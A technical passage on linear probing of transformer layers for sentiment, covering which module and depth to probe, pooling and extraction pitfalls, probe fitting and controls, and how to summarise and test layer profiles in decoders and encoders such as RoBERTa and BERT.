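| First normalisation | $n_1=\text{Norm}(x)$ | the running sum, rescaled |
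| Attention output | $a=\text{Attn}(n_1)$ | only what attention adds in this layer |
| First addition | $m=x+a$ | the running sum after attention |
| Second normalisation | $n_2=\text{Norm}(m)$ | that sum, rescaled |
| First feed-forward matrix | $u=W_1n_2$ | the inputs to the feed-forward units |
| Feed-forward activation | $z=\sigma(u)$ | the units after the nonlinear function $\sigma$ |
| Second feed-forward matrix | $f=W_2z$ | only what the feed-forward step adds |
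| Second addition | $x'=m+f$ | the residual stream after the layer |

(Llama, Qwen and Gemma also multiply the activation by a second projection of $n_2$.)

A profile of the attention output therefore shows what attention adds at each layer, rather than everything the residual stream has accumulated by then. If sentiment is decodable from the attention output at layer 8 but not at layer 9, attention at layer 9 has probably added nothing new about sentiment, though the residual stream may still hold everything that layer 8 wrote.

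Normalisation is less straightforward. The models in question use a version that divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant:

$$n_2=g\odot\frac{m}{\text{rms}(m)}$$

For a single token, normalisation barely changes what a linear probe can separate. The score $w\cdot n_2$ is positive exactly when $(w\odot g)\cdot m$ is positive, so if we ignore the probe's constant term, any boundary available after normalisation was also available before it. This no longer holds under mean pooling, because tokens with long vectors dominate a mean of raw states, while normalising before averaging gives all the vectors a similar length.

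### 144,000 probes on vision and language models

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) fitted more than 144,000 probes, covering all eight places in every layer. Nearly 90,000 of these probes were for 15 vision models and 18 image datasets. The feed-forward activation was the best place to probe for 64.8% of those model-dataset pairs, most often in the final layer.

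The other 54,000 or so cover nine language models, all decoders: Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion) and Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion). The study therefore provides no evidence about text encoders, although its vision models include image encoders. The tasks are 24 text classification datasets in 31 languages. Odonnat and colleagues averaged over content tokens only, leaving out padding and special tokens such as CLS and the start-of-text and end-of-text markers.

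For language, the best place to probe was the second normalisation in eight of the nine models, and never the residual stream. The best depth was around 70% for Qwen3 and near 50% for Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Based on these results, Odonnat and colleagues propose always probing the second normalisation at 60% depth. Averaged over tasks and models, this rule beats probing the final residual stream by 2.44 points. That is 86.0% of the gain from an exhaustive search over layers and places, while searching only the layers of the residual stream achieves 39.3%. The 86.0% is probably somewhat too high, since the rule was chosen and evaluated on the same 24 tasks.

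Eight of the tasks concern the attitude or valence of a text. These are the accuracies averaged over the nine models:

| Task | Texts | Final residual stream | Residual stream at 60% | Second normalisation at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian store reviews | 182 | 50.2% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| PolEmo2.0-OUT (Polish) | 494 | 44.3% | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| Hindi reviews | 2,048 | 51.2% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
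| Financial news | 2,264 | 64.3% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| NusaX (Indonesian local languages) | 4,800 | 58.0% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Poems | 209 | 39.8% | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Estonian news (valence) | 818 | 37.2% | 39.6% | 40.5% |
| Kurdish texts | 1,987 | 60.8% | 62.9% | 63.4% |

The rows separate the effects of depth and place. Moving down to 60% depth within the residual stream raises the average score by 3.8 points on the eight sentiment tasks but lowers it by 1.1 points on the other sixteen. Switching to the second normalisation at that depth then adds 1.5 points on the sentiment tasks and 2.1 on the others. Depth thus matters more than place for sentiment, although the paper's averages over all tasks suggest the opposite. On Korean sarcasm detection, however, the final residual stream scores 61.3% and the rule only 58.7%.

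These accuracies are low partly because the benchmark fits each probe on only 8 to 16 texts per label, repeating this ten times. The Bulgarian test set is also so small that a single model's accuracy has a standard error of nearly 4 points, although the three columns rank in the same order in all nine models. Larger models show exceptions elsewhere. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy on financial news falls from 66.5% at the final residual stream to 64.2% under the rule. The published rows compare only two depths, so they show that sentiment is usually easier to decode at 60% depth than at the end, but not where accuracy peaks.

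The advantage of the second normalisation may come more from scale than from content. For images, Odonnat and colleagues standardised every coordinate before fitting. For language, they followed the benchmark's protocol, which fits a logistic regression to the pooled vectors with a fixed penalty and at most 100 iterations. Coordinates of very unequal size can slow such a fit and distort the penalty. Repeating the language experiment with standardised coordinates would show how much of the advantage remains.

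### Learning the weights instead of choosing them

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the classifier learn which tokens and layers to use. They worked with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 28-layer decoder, and froze the model. Within each layer, a small component gives every token a weight:

$$s_i=\tanh(q\cdot h_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad v=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i$$

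where the vector $q$ is learned. A second component of the same form then weights the 29 resulting vectors, one for the embeddings and one for each layer, and a linear classifier takes their weighted sum. The simplest alternative replaces both steps with a fixed mean or maximum. The most elaborate uses attention heads of its own, with about 35 million trainable parameters.

| Readout over all tokens and layers | IMDb | SST-2 |
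|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean or maximum | 94.07% | 92.29% |
| Learned weights | 95.05% | 94.42% |
| Added attention heads | 95.15% | 95.39% |

Learned weights improve results by one point on IMDb and two on SST-2. But these weights depend on the hidden states, so the classifier is no longer a linear probe, and part of the gain may come from this extra flexibility.

The learned layer weights are not a layer profile either. On correctly classified SST-2 texts, the weights for positive sentences concentrate on layers 17 to 28, and those for negative sentences on the embeddings and layer 28. Meyoyan and Del Corro take this as evidence that different features of sentiment emerge at different depths. But the weights differ by class, so they may help classify the text. A layer could receive a large weight because its vector pushes the total towards "negative", even if a probe on that layer alone would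 perform poorly.

The formula also forces the weights to spread out. Since $\tanh$ stays between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than $e^2\approx 7.4$ times another. Among 29 levels, none can receive more than about 21% of the weight, so this component could not select one layer even if that layer held all the usable evidence. In a 300-token review, no token can receive more than about 2.4%.

### Extraction errors that distort the profile

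Software usually processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones to a common length $N$. If the code then averages over all $N$ positions, the result is

$$v=\frac{T}{N}\,v_{\text{mean}}+\frac{N-T}{N}\,\bar p$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean state of the padding. The vector now depends on how long the text is compared with the others in its batch. Last-token pooling has its own version of the mistake: when the padding is on the right, position $N$ holds a padding token. In a decoder that token may still be able to attend to the review, so the probe can score well enough to hide the error. Processing a text once alone and once in a batch exposes both problems, because the two vectors should agree up to rounding.

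In many decoders, the first token's vector has a far larger norm than the others over most of the middle layers, which can distort a mean over tokens. If its norm is 1,000 in a 20-token text where the others have norm 10, it contributes 50 to the mean, while the other nineteen together contribute at most 9.5. If the first token is a start marker, it contributes the same vector divided by the number of tokens in each text, so the mean mostly encodes text length. If the tokenizer adds no start marker, as with GPT-2 and Qwen3, the oversized vector belongs to the review's first word. The resulting dip or plateau in decoding accuracy falls in the middle layers, where accuracy might otherwise peak. Excluding the first position or normalising each token's vector before averaging prevents this.

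Papers and tools number layers differently. Meyoyan and Del Corro count the embeddings as layer 0, so their layer 17 is the seventeenth transformer layer. Odonnat and colleagues count the first transformer layer as 0, so their 60% depth in a 28-layer model, index 16, is also the seventeenth. In a 12-layer model, confusing the two conventions shifts a peak by 8% of the model's depth, enough to create or remove a difference between two architectures. A convenient way to check whether layer 0 is the embeddings is to fit a mean-pooled probe there, which should give a word the same weight wherever it appears, apart from the effect of position vectors.

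Many decoders apply one more normalisation after the last layer, before predicting the next token. For GPT-2 and Llama, the widely used Transformers software library applies this step to the last set of hidden states it returns but not to the earlier ones. A profile drawn from that output can jump or drop at its final point for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Odonnat and colleagues took the last layer's output before the final normalisation, so their final-layer baseline is not the vector that most users of the library would probe. BERT normalises after every layer, so its profile has no such break. A comparison of BERT with GPT-2 should therefore treat every decoder layer alike, either by normalising each one or by taking the last layer's state before the final normalisation.

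## Fitting the probe and reading a layer off the curve

Pooling leaves one vector per text at every layer. The labels are the same throughout, so each layer now poses its own classification problem, with identical answers and different inputs. A careful researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the model, compute all the vectors once and store them.
2. Divide the texts into training, validation and test sets with the same share of positive texts in each (a stratified split). Use the same division at every layer, or a difference between two layers could come from a difference between texts.
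3. Standardise every coordinate: subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, taking both from the training texts alone.
4. At each layer, fit a logistic regression on the training texts for several penalty strengths, for example seven values from 0.0001 to 100.
5. At each layer, keep the penalty with the lowest validation loss. If the study will name one best layer, choose it on the validation texts too.
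6. Score the probes on the test texts, once, and report those accuracies.

Let $z_i$ be the standardised vector of text $i$, and $y_i$ its label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The probe gives the text a probability $p_i=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot z_i+b)})$ of being positive, and fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w,b)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

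The first part is the log loss, which is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part is a penalty on large weights, with strength $\lambda$. Without standardisation, a coordinate with small values would need a large weight to have much effect, so the penalty would suppress it for reasons unrelated to sentiment.

Scikit-learn uses $C = 1/(\lambda n)$ instead of $\lambda$. At the default $C=1$, $\lambda$ is 0.01 with 100 texts but 0.0001 with 10,000, so two studies with "default settings" may have used very different penalties.

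Published procedures vary. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fits one logistic regression per layer to standardised states, with a stratified 80/20 split. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (2026) uses cross-validation, where each part of the data serves as the test set in turn. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is a better measure than plain accuracy when one label is much more common than the other.

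Choosing the layer on validation data avoids an upward bias in its test accuracy. Suppose the probes at all 12 layers of a model had a true accuracy of 90%. On 872 sentences, the size of SST-2's validation set, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of 1 point, and the best of 12 independent measurements would be about 1.7 points too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because probes at different layers tend to misclassify the same texts.

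### Hidden size and the number of texts

A linear probe on vectors with $d$ coordinates can fit any labelling of $d+1$ texts, even a random one, if the vectors are in general position. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that it can still fit half of all possible labellings of $2(d+1)$ texts. BERT-base vectors have 768 coordinates, so a probe on them reaches that halfway point at 1,538 texts. Llama 3 8B vectors have 4,096, so a probe on them reaches it at 8,194. With 4,000 training reviews, the Llama probe could fit any labels, while the BERT probe would fail on almost every random labelling.

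Comparing the two models on those 4,000 reviews therefore mixes two effects. The extra coordinates may contain useful information about sentiment, but they also give the probe more room to overfit. It helps to tune the penalty separately for each model and to plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy for probes trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 texts and so on. If one model's curve is still climbing at the largest size and the other's is flat, the ranking could change with more data. The problem is milder within a single model, since every layer has the same number of coordinates.

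*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the required training size from a general bound on a classifier's error. For 4,096 coordinates and a margin of 5 points, the estimate is about 40,000 texts. I think the calculation miscounts the possible probes. If each of $d+1$ weights can take $2^{32}$ values, there are $(2^{32})^{d+1}$ possible probes, but the paper uses $2^{32}\times(d+1)$. With the larger count, the margin exceeds 100 points even at 65,536 texts, so the bound can't be used to choose a training size. The paper's experiments on test-set size don't depend on the bound.

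Size alone can also raise a score. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, compared ways of turning word embeddings into a sentence vector, and found these accuracies on SST-2:

| Sentence vector | Coordinates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled word embeddings | 300 | 80.0% |
| Embeddings multiplied by a random matrix, then pooled | 4,096 | 81.8% |
| Untrained recurrent network (echo state network) | 4,096 | 83.0% |
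| InferSent, a trained sentence encoder | 4,096 | 83.5% |

An untrained network matched 3 points of InferSent's 3.5-point lead over pooled embeddings. Wieting and Kiela recommend comparing any encoder against a random projection of the same size. With mean pooling, the projection needs a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. Otherwise the probe's weights and the random matrix multiply out to one set of weights on the original embeddings, and the extra coordinates only change how the penalty works.

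### What the other controls rule out

| Control | What the researcher changes | What a clear difference rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection of equal size | replaces the layer's vectors with randomly expanded word embeddings | that the number of coordinates explains the score |
| Untrained model | replaces the trained layers with random ones | that mixing the words at random would do as well |
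| Control task | replaces the labels with arbitrary ones | that the probe succeeds by memorising |
| Nonlinear probe | replaces the linear probe with a small network | that the pooled vector lacks the information the linear probe missed |
| Description length | replaces accuracy with the cost of transmitting the labels | that two layers with equal accuracy are equally easy to read |

An untrained baseline can keep the trained model's word embeddings or use random ones. Keeping them makes the test stricter, because both models then start with the same information about individual words. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, did this with ELMo on part-of-speech tagging. A probe reached 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% after random layers and 97.8% at the better of the trained layers. Two thirds of the improvement over the embeddings therefore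 required no training of the layers. The random layers also scored almost the same as one another, so the difference between the trained layers came from training. For sentiment, plotting the untrained model's curve with the trained model's would show how much of the rise occurs without training the layers.

A nonlinear probe helps to interpret a low linear score. Suppose the linear probe reaches 80% at layer 3 and 90% at layer 6, while a small network reaches 90% at both. Then the pooled vector at layer 3 already holds the extra information, and the layers in between make it linearly decodable, like the feed-forward step that turned praise and reversal into a single coordinate. If both probes improve between layers 3 and 6, the information may not have reached the pooled position by layer 3, or it may be there in a form that the small network can't use either.

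### Control tasks, for words and for sentences

Hewitt and Liang tested memorisation with a control task, in which each word has an arbitrary tag that it keeps wherever it occurs. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on these arbitrary tags.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change their order. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

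Pimentel and colleagues object to selectivity because pure memorisation is the best strategy for a control task, which makes the task unlike any natural labelling. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which trains a prompt instead of a classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By selectivity, this was the worst method tested, although another comparison in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control accuracy need not come from the probe alone, because the representations may themselves help with the random task.

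Selectivity has a more basic problem when the probe classifies whole sentences. Hewitt and Liang note that control accuracy has a ceiling, which is the share of test words that also occur in training plus correct guesses on the rest. This ceiling is high for words because most of them recur, but reviews almost never do. If the researcher gives every review a random label, nothing learned from the training reviews helps with the test reviews, and the expected accuracy is 50% for any probe at any layer. Selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, so it ranks the layers in the same order as accuracy.

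Surveys tend to omit this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, defines a control task as assigning random labels to inputs and takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. For sentences, high selectivity mainly shows that no duplicates or coding errors leaked test labels into training. Bollepally and colleagues' near-chance score on shuffled emotion labels is a useful check for such leaks. Training accuracy on shuffled labels is also worth reporting because it shows how much the probe can memorise.

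A control is more informative when it uses a feature that recurs across examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different positions in a model's written reasoning to predict whether transplanting a state will succeed. States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Both controls use the penalty chosen for the real probe. Against the second control, all 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

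In a set with many reviews per film, films could take the place of positions. Giving each film one random label would measure how well the probe can identify films. Shuffling the real labels among reviews of the same film would keep each film's share of favourable reviews, so a probe that relied only on which films were popular would score no higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. A third option is to give every word a random value of +1 or −1 and label each text by the sign of the sum. Because the same words recur in different texts, a probe could score well above 50% on this control at layers where word identity is easy to decode.

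### The cost of sending the labels

Voita and Titov replace accuracy with a measure of how much effort the labels take to learn. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives probability $p(y_i\mid z_i)$ to the right label, the cost is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(y_i\mid z_i)$$

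This is the log loss again, summed over texts and measured in bits. They also have to agree on the probe, and a complicated probe costs more to describe. One version of the method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly. The online code charges indirectly, and it is easier to use because it needs only ordinary probes. Alice sends a first block of labels without any probe, both train a probe on that block, and she uses it to send the next. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at texts $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$, the total is

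$$t_1\log_2K-\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}}\log_2 p_s(y_i\mid z_i)$$

where $p_s$ is the probe trained on the first $t_s$ texts.

Suppose Alice sends 800 sentiment labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits. If probes at layer 4 then need 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 bits per label for the other three blocks, the total is 100 + 80 + 120 + 200 = 500 bits. If probes at layer 3 need 0.95, 0.85 and 0.5 bits, the total is 565. The final probes are equally good at both layers, but layer 4 has the lower total because its earlier probes predict better from the same number of examples.

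In Voita and Titov's experiments, description length distinguished the real task from the control task when accuracy did not. On ELMo's embeddings, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. They also found that the random seed affected which of ELMo's two upper layers was more accurate, but not how the layers ranked by description length. That instability in accuracy partly reflects their choice of probe. A penalised logistic regression has a single best solution, so fitting it to convergence gives the same probe from any starting point, although a new split of the data can still change the ranking.

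### Predicting the vector from the label

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, propose running the probe in reverse. Instead of predicting a property from the hidden state, they predict the hidden state from a list of known properties, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights). They measure the share of variance the prediction misses,

$$UV=\frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}}=1-R^2,$$

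then remove one property from the list, refit, and see how much this share rises. The rise is the property's contribution beyond what the others already explain. An ordinary probe for grammatical category might succeed because it recognises words. Here, if word identity is on the list, grammar gets credit only for what words can't account for.

They applied the method to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech model. In BERT, removing either word embeddings or syntactic features from the list made the reconstruction worse, and removing word embeddings had the larger effect. In a version of wav2vec2 trained to identify speakers, speech sounds were still decodable in the top layers but contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction.

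This approach has not replaced the ordinary probe for finding sentiment, and the two can disagree sharply. Suppose a vector has 768 independent coordinates, each with variance 1, and sentiment shifts one of them by +3 or −3. A linear probe then classifies 99.9% of texts correctly, but sentiment accounts for only 9 of the total variance of 777, or 1.2%.

For a sentiment study, the list might contain word content, length, topic and the polarity label. This would give a second profile of how much variance polarity explains in each layer once the other properties are known. Shen and colleagues caution that a property's contribution depends on how richly the researcher describes it, so comparing a one-bit label with a 300-coordinate word embedding is risky, though comparing the same label across layers is safer. Like the ordinary probe, the method finds only associations.

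### Four answers from one profile

Let $A_\ell$ be the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$ of $L$. Four summaries of the profile are in use or easy to justify:

- The onset layer is the first with $A_\ell\ge\tau$, for a threshold $\tau$ that the researcher fixes in advance.
- The peak layer is the one with the highest $A_\ell$.
- The earliest near-peak layer is the first within one point of the highest accuracy.
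- The centre of mass is the average relative depth, weighted by each layer's gain over the lowest one:

$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,g_\ell}{L\sum_\ell g_\ell},\qquad g_\ell=A_\ell-\min_k A_k$$

Here is an invented profile for a six-layer model:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.905 | 0.89 |
| Gain over the lowest layer | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.09 |

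The gains add up to 0.415, and the gains times their layer numbers add up to 1.785. The centre of mass is therefore at layer 1.785 / 0.415 = 4.30, or 0.72 of the depth.

| Summary | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Onset at 0.85 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Earliest near-peak | 4 | 0.67 |
| Centre of mass | 4.30 | 0.72 |
| Peak | 5 | 0.83 |

Given the same six numbers, one paper could report that sentiment becomes decodable halfway through this model, and another that this happens five sixths of the way through.

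The onset depends on the threshold. It would be layer 2 at a threshold of 0.83 and layer 4 at 0.89. Setting the threshold relative to the lexical baseline, for instance 3 points above it, at least makes the onset interpretable. The near-peak layer can be much earlier than the peak. *Reading Between the Layers* reports both for encoders trained with masked language modelling, using mean pooling on four classification datasets, including SST-2. The exact peak was in the first third of the model in 53.6% of 56 cases, while the earliest layer within a point of the peak was in the first third in 87.5%.

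The centre of mass uses every layer, so a chance high score at one layer moves it less, but it needs the subtraction. With raw accuracies as weights, the example gives 0.59, almost the same as the 0.58 from a flat profile. The centre of mass also misleads when a profile has two peaks. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that classification performance in its language models rises, falls at intermediate depth and recovers near the top. The centre of mass of such a profile can fall in the dip, where the label is relatively hard to decode.

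Some researchers plot each layer's gain over the previous one, as in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*. The gains here are 4, 4, 2, 0.5 and −1.5 points. Gains are noisier than the accuracies when the two layers are scored on separate test sets. Scoring both layers on the same test set reduces this noise.

### How certain is the peak?

If a probe classifies a share $A$ of $n$ test texts correctly, an approximate 95% interval for its accuracy is

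$$A\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

Suppose the invented profile comes from 2,000 test texts. The interval runs from 89.2% to 91.8% at layer 5 and from 87.6% to 90.4% at layer 6. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the layers differ, because both probes classified the same texts, and many texts are easy or hard for both.

A paired test looks only at the texts on which the two probes disagree. In McNemar's test, which Zhu and colleagues use to compare probes, $b$ is the number of texts that only the first probe gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right:

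$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. (They write the formula with proportions, but the test needs counts. With proportions the result could never exceed 1.) Some invented disagreements that fit the profile:

| Comparison | Only layer 5 right | Only the other right | $\chi^2$ | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5 and layer 4 | 50 | 40 | 1.1 | −0.4 to 1.4 points |
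| Layer 5 and layer 6 | 75 | 45 | 7.5 | 0.4 to 2.6 points |

So layer 5 beats layer 6 despite the overlapping intervals, but its lead over layer 4 could easily be chance. Comparing the peak with all five other layers needs a correction, because running five tests raises the risk of a false positive. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 5, the next by 4 and so on. The difference from layer 6 remains significant after the correction, assuming the three lowest layers have smaller p-values.

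A study needs about 14,000 test texts for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point lead if the probes' predictions still differ on 4.5% of them, as they do for layers 4 and 5 here. IMDb has enough, but SST-2 does not. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues also needed large test sets. In one, 1,024 test sentences were too few to separate BERT from static word embeddings on verb tense, even though accuracy differed by about 3.5 points, but 4,096 were enough.

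A plateau is therefore better reported as a range, such as "layers 4 to 5, relative depth 0.67 to 0.83, with the highest measured accuracy at layer 5". The range contains the layers that the test can't distinguish from the best one, so it depends on the size of the test set. With 872 texts and the same rates of disagreement, the range would also include layer 6.

A bootstrap can give an interval for any of the four summaries. The researcher draws 2,000 texts from the test set with replacement, keeps each text's results for all layers together, recomputes the summary, and repeats this a few thousand times. In the example, layer 5 would score higher than layer 4 in roughly 85% of the draws. The bootstrap holds the fitted probes fixed, so the researcher should also refit them on several training splits and widen the range if the peak moves.

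## Layer profiles in encoder-only models

RoBERTa-base is a 12-layer encoder with BERT's design but without BERT's sentence-level training task. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, froze it, averaged the word vectors of each SST-2 sentence and fitted a linear probe at every layer. These are their results on the validation set:

| Layer | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) |
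|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 0.643 |
| 1 | 81.5% | 0.645 |
| 2 | 81.3% | 0.630 |
| 3 | 84.5% | 0.574 |
| 4 | 85.0% | 0.545 |
| 5 | 86.9% | 0.489 |
| 6 | 87.0% | 0.484 |
| 7 | 87.7% | 0.462 |
| 8 | 86.8% | 0.467 |
| 9 | 86.0% | 0.494 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 0.508 |
| 11 | 85.0% | 0.527 |
| 12 | 84.3% | 0.583 |

Accuracy in the first two layers is barely higher than with the averaged word embeddings at layer 0. It first exceeds the layer-0 score by three points at layer 3 (relative depth 0.25), comes within a point of its maximum at layer 5 (0.42) and peaks at layer 7 (0.58). The centre of mass is at a relative depth of 0.60.

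The layer 7 probe correctly classifies about six more of the 872 sentences than the layer 6 probe, so "layers 5 to 8" is a better description of the peak. It correctly classifies about 30 more than the layer 12 probe. Before correction for multiple comparisons, that difference would be significant under McNemar's test unless the two probes had almost no errors in common.

Log loss shows a steeper decline than accuracy. A balanced binary label carries 1 bit, so the probe extracts about 0.36 bits at layer 0 (the word embeddings), 0.54 at layer 7 and 0.42 at layer 12. Two thirds of the information gained between layers 0 and 7 is no longer linearly usable at layer 12.

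One explanation would be that the upper layers discard the identity of the input words, and the words' polarity with it. Hewitt and colleagues designed their method to test this sort of explanation. They give the probe the layer-0 vector $B$ alongside the layer's own vector $h_\ell$, and subtract what $B$ achieves alone:

$$\text{Perf}([B;\,h_\ell])-\text{Perf}([B;\,0])$$

A layer then loses nothing for having dropped information that $B$ still supplies. For parts of speech, much of the apparent decline in the upper layers disappears. For sentiment, the trend across layers stays the same. The upper layers of RoBERTa therefore seem to make harder to read what the middle layers had worked out from context, and not just the polarity of individual words. (Masked language modelling, which prepares the last layers to predict words, is a likely reason.)

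Diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly restoring corrupted tokens, are a useful comparison because every token can attend to the whole text, as in an encoder. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed two such models, each with 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) and 124 million parameters. In MDLM, which learns to fill in masked tokens, sentiment accuracy rose from 80.9% at layer 0 to 84.7% at layer 8 and then stayed within a point of that. In SEDD, which has the same architecture but a different training objective, accuracy fell from 81.5% to 77.8% at layer 4, then rose to a maximum of 83.2% at layer 11. The two profiles differ, so attention to the whole text evidently does not determine their shape.

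### Reading a sentence's sentiment from one word

The closest early counterpart for BERT, *On the Hierarchical Information in a Single Contextualised Word Representation* (Slack, Hardey and Al Moubayed, 2020), uses a harder label and a different readout. It trains linear classifiers on individual word vectors from frozen BERT-base. The labels come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (the source of SST-2), which breaks each sentence into nested phrases and rates every phrase on a five-class scale. For "good" in "The film was not good", the parent phrase might be "not good" and the grandparent "was not good".

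| What the probe predicts from one word's vector | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of the word itself | 92.8% | 92.8% (layer 1) | 88.3% |
| Parent phrase | 60.1% | 63.4% (layer 9) | 62.7% |
| Grandparent phrase | 47.5% | 53.9% (layer 9) | 53.3% |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 39.9% | 48.4% (layer 10) | 48.2% |
| Whole sentence | 32.3% | 42.2% (layer 12) | 42.2% |

The sentiment of larger phrases is most linearly decodable in later layers. We would expect this if each layer adds information from slightly more distant words, making a word's own sentiment harder to recover.

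The trend is more reliable than the exact layers. With 2,210 test sentences, the standard error of the bottom row is about one point, so layers 10 to 12 are effectively tied there. The phrase columns also partly measure grammar. When a word is too high in the tree to have, for example, a great-grandparent phrase, the correct answer is "None", and a probe can learn to predict this from sentence structure without any information about sentiment.

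At first sight the bottom row conflicts with the RoBERTa profile, which declines after layer 7. But the RoBERTa probe read an average over all words, whereas a single word's vector, like a CLS token's, depends on attention for the rest of the sentence and so tends to mature later. (The two experiments also differ in model and number of classes, so they can't show how much of the gap the readout explains.)

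### 617 peaks from 25 models

The broadest evidence on encoders comes from *Reading Between the Layers*, which covers 25 models with 66 to 581 million parameters and 13 datasets. Twelve of the models are encoders trained with masked language modelling or a related objective, including BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa-v3 and ModernBERT, a 2025 redesign of BERT. For each combination of model, dataset, pooling rule and probe type, the study averaged the scores over three random seeds and recorded the best layer, which gave 617 best layers in total.

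Its headline contrast is that mean-pooled profiles peak in the first third of the model in 61.1% of runs, while CLS profiles peak in the last third in 66.8%. As stated, the comparison is unfair. All the mean-pooled runs are text classification, whereas the CLS runs also include comparing sentences and answering multiple-choice questions. The published tables allow a fairer one, because they give enough of the other readouts' results to put limits on the CLS runs for classification alone:

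| Classification runs | Number | Peak in first third | Peak in middle third | Peak in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readouts | 287 | 42.2% | 9.8% | 48.1% |
| Mean pooling | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| CLS token | 107 | at most 10% | not determined | at least 77% |

The contrast is therefore stronger when the task is the same. The best mean-pooled layer also beat the best CLS layer in 96.3% of 107 matched classification comparisons, by 8.3 points on average. Pretraining probably affects how much information the CLS vector holds. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found RoBERTa's CLS vector much worse than BERT's at revealing whether two clauses had been swapped, and attributed this to RoBERTa's lack of a sentence-level objective.

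In the study's encoders trained with plain masked language modelling, a layer in the first third comes within a point of the best layer in 60.4% of classification runs overall. This rate depends heavily on the readout. It is 87.5% with mean pooling, as mentioned earlier, and about 33% with CLS.

These figures are not specific to sentiment, because the study pools its layer results across classification datasets and reports none for SST-2 or Emotion alone. SST-2 accounts for 48 of the 287 runs and Emotion for 79. The other 160 classify news by topic or banking queries by purpose. Among the 96 mean-pooled runs of the twelve masked-type encoders, 54 peak in the first third of the layers. Only 24 of the 96 use SST-2, so all or none of the SST-2 runs could be among those 54.

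RoBERTa-base is one of the twelve. In the profile by Hewitt and colleagues, its SST-2 peak falls in the middle third, where fewer than one in ten mean-pooled classification runs peak. *Steering Without Breaking* reports that sentiment peaks before topic in diffusion models (layer 8 versus layer 11 in MDLM), although one might expect topic to need fewer layers because a few keywords are usually enough to identify it. I would not rely on the pooled percentages to place sentiment earlier or later.

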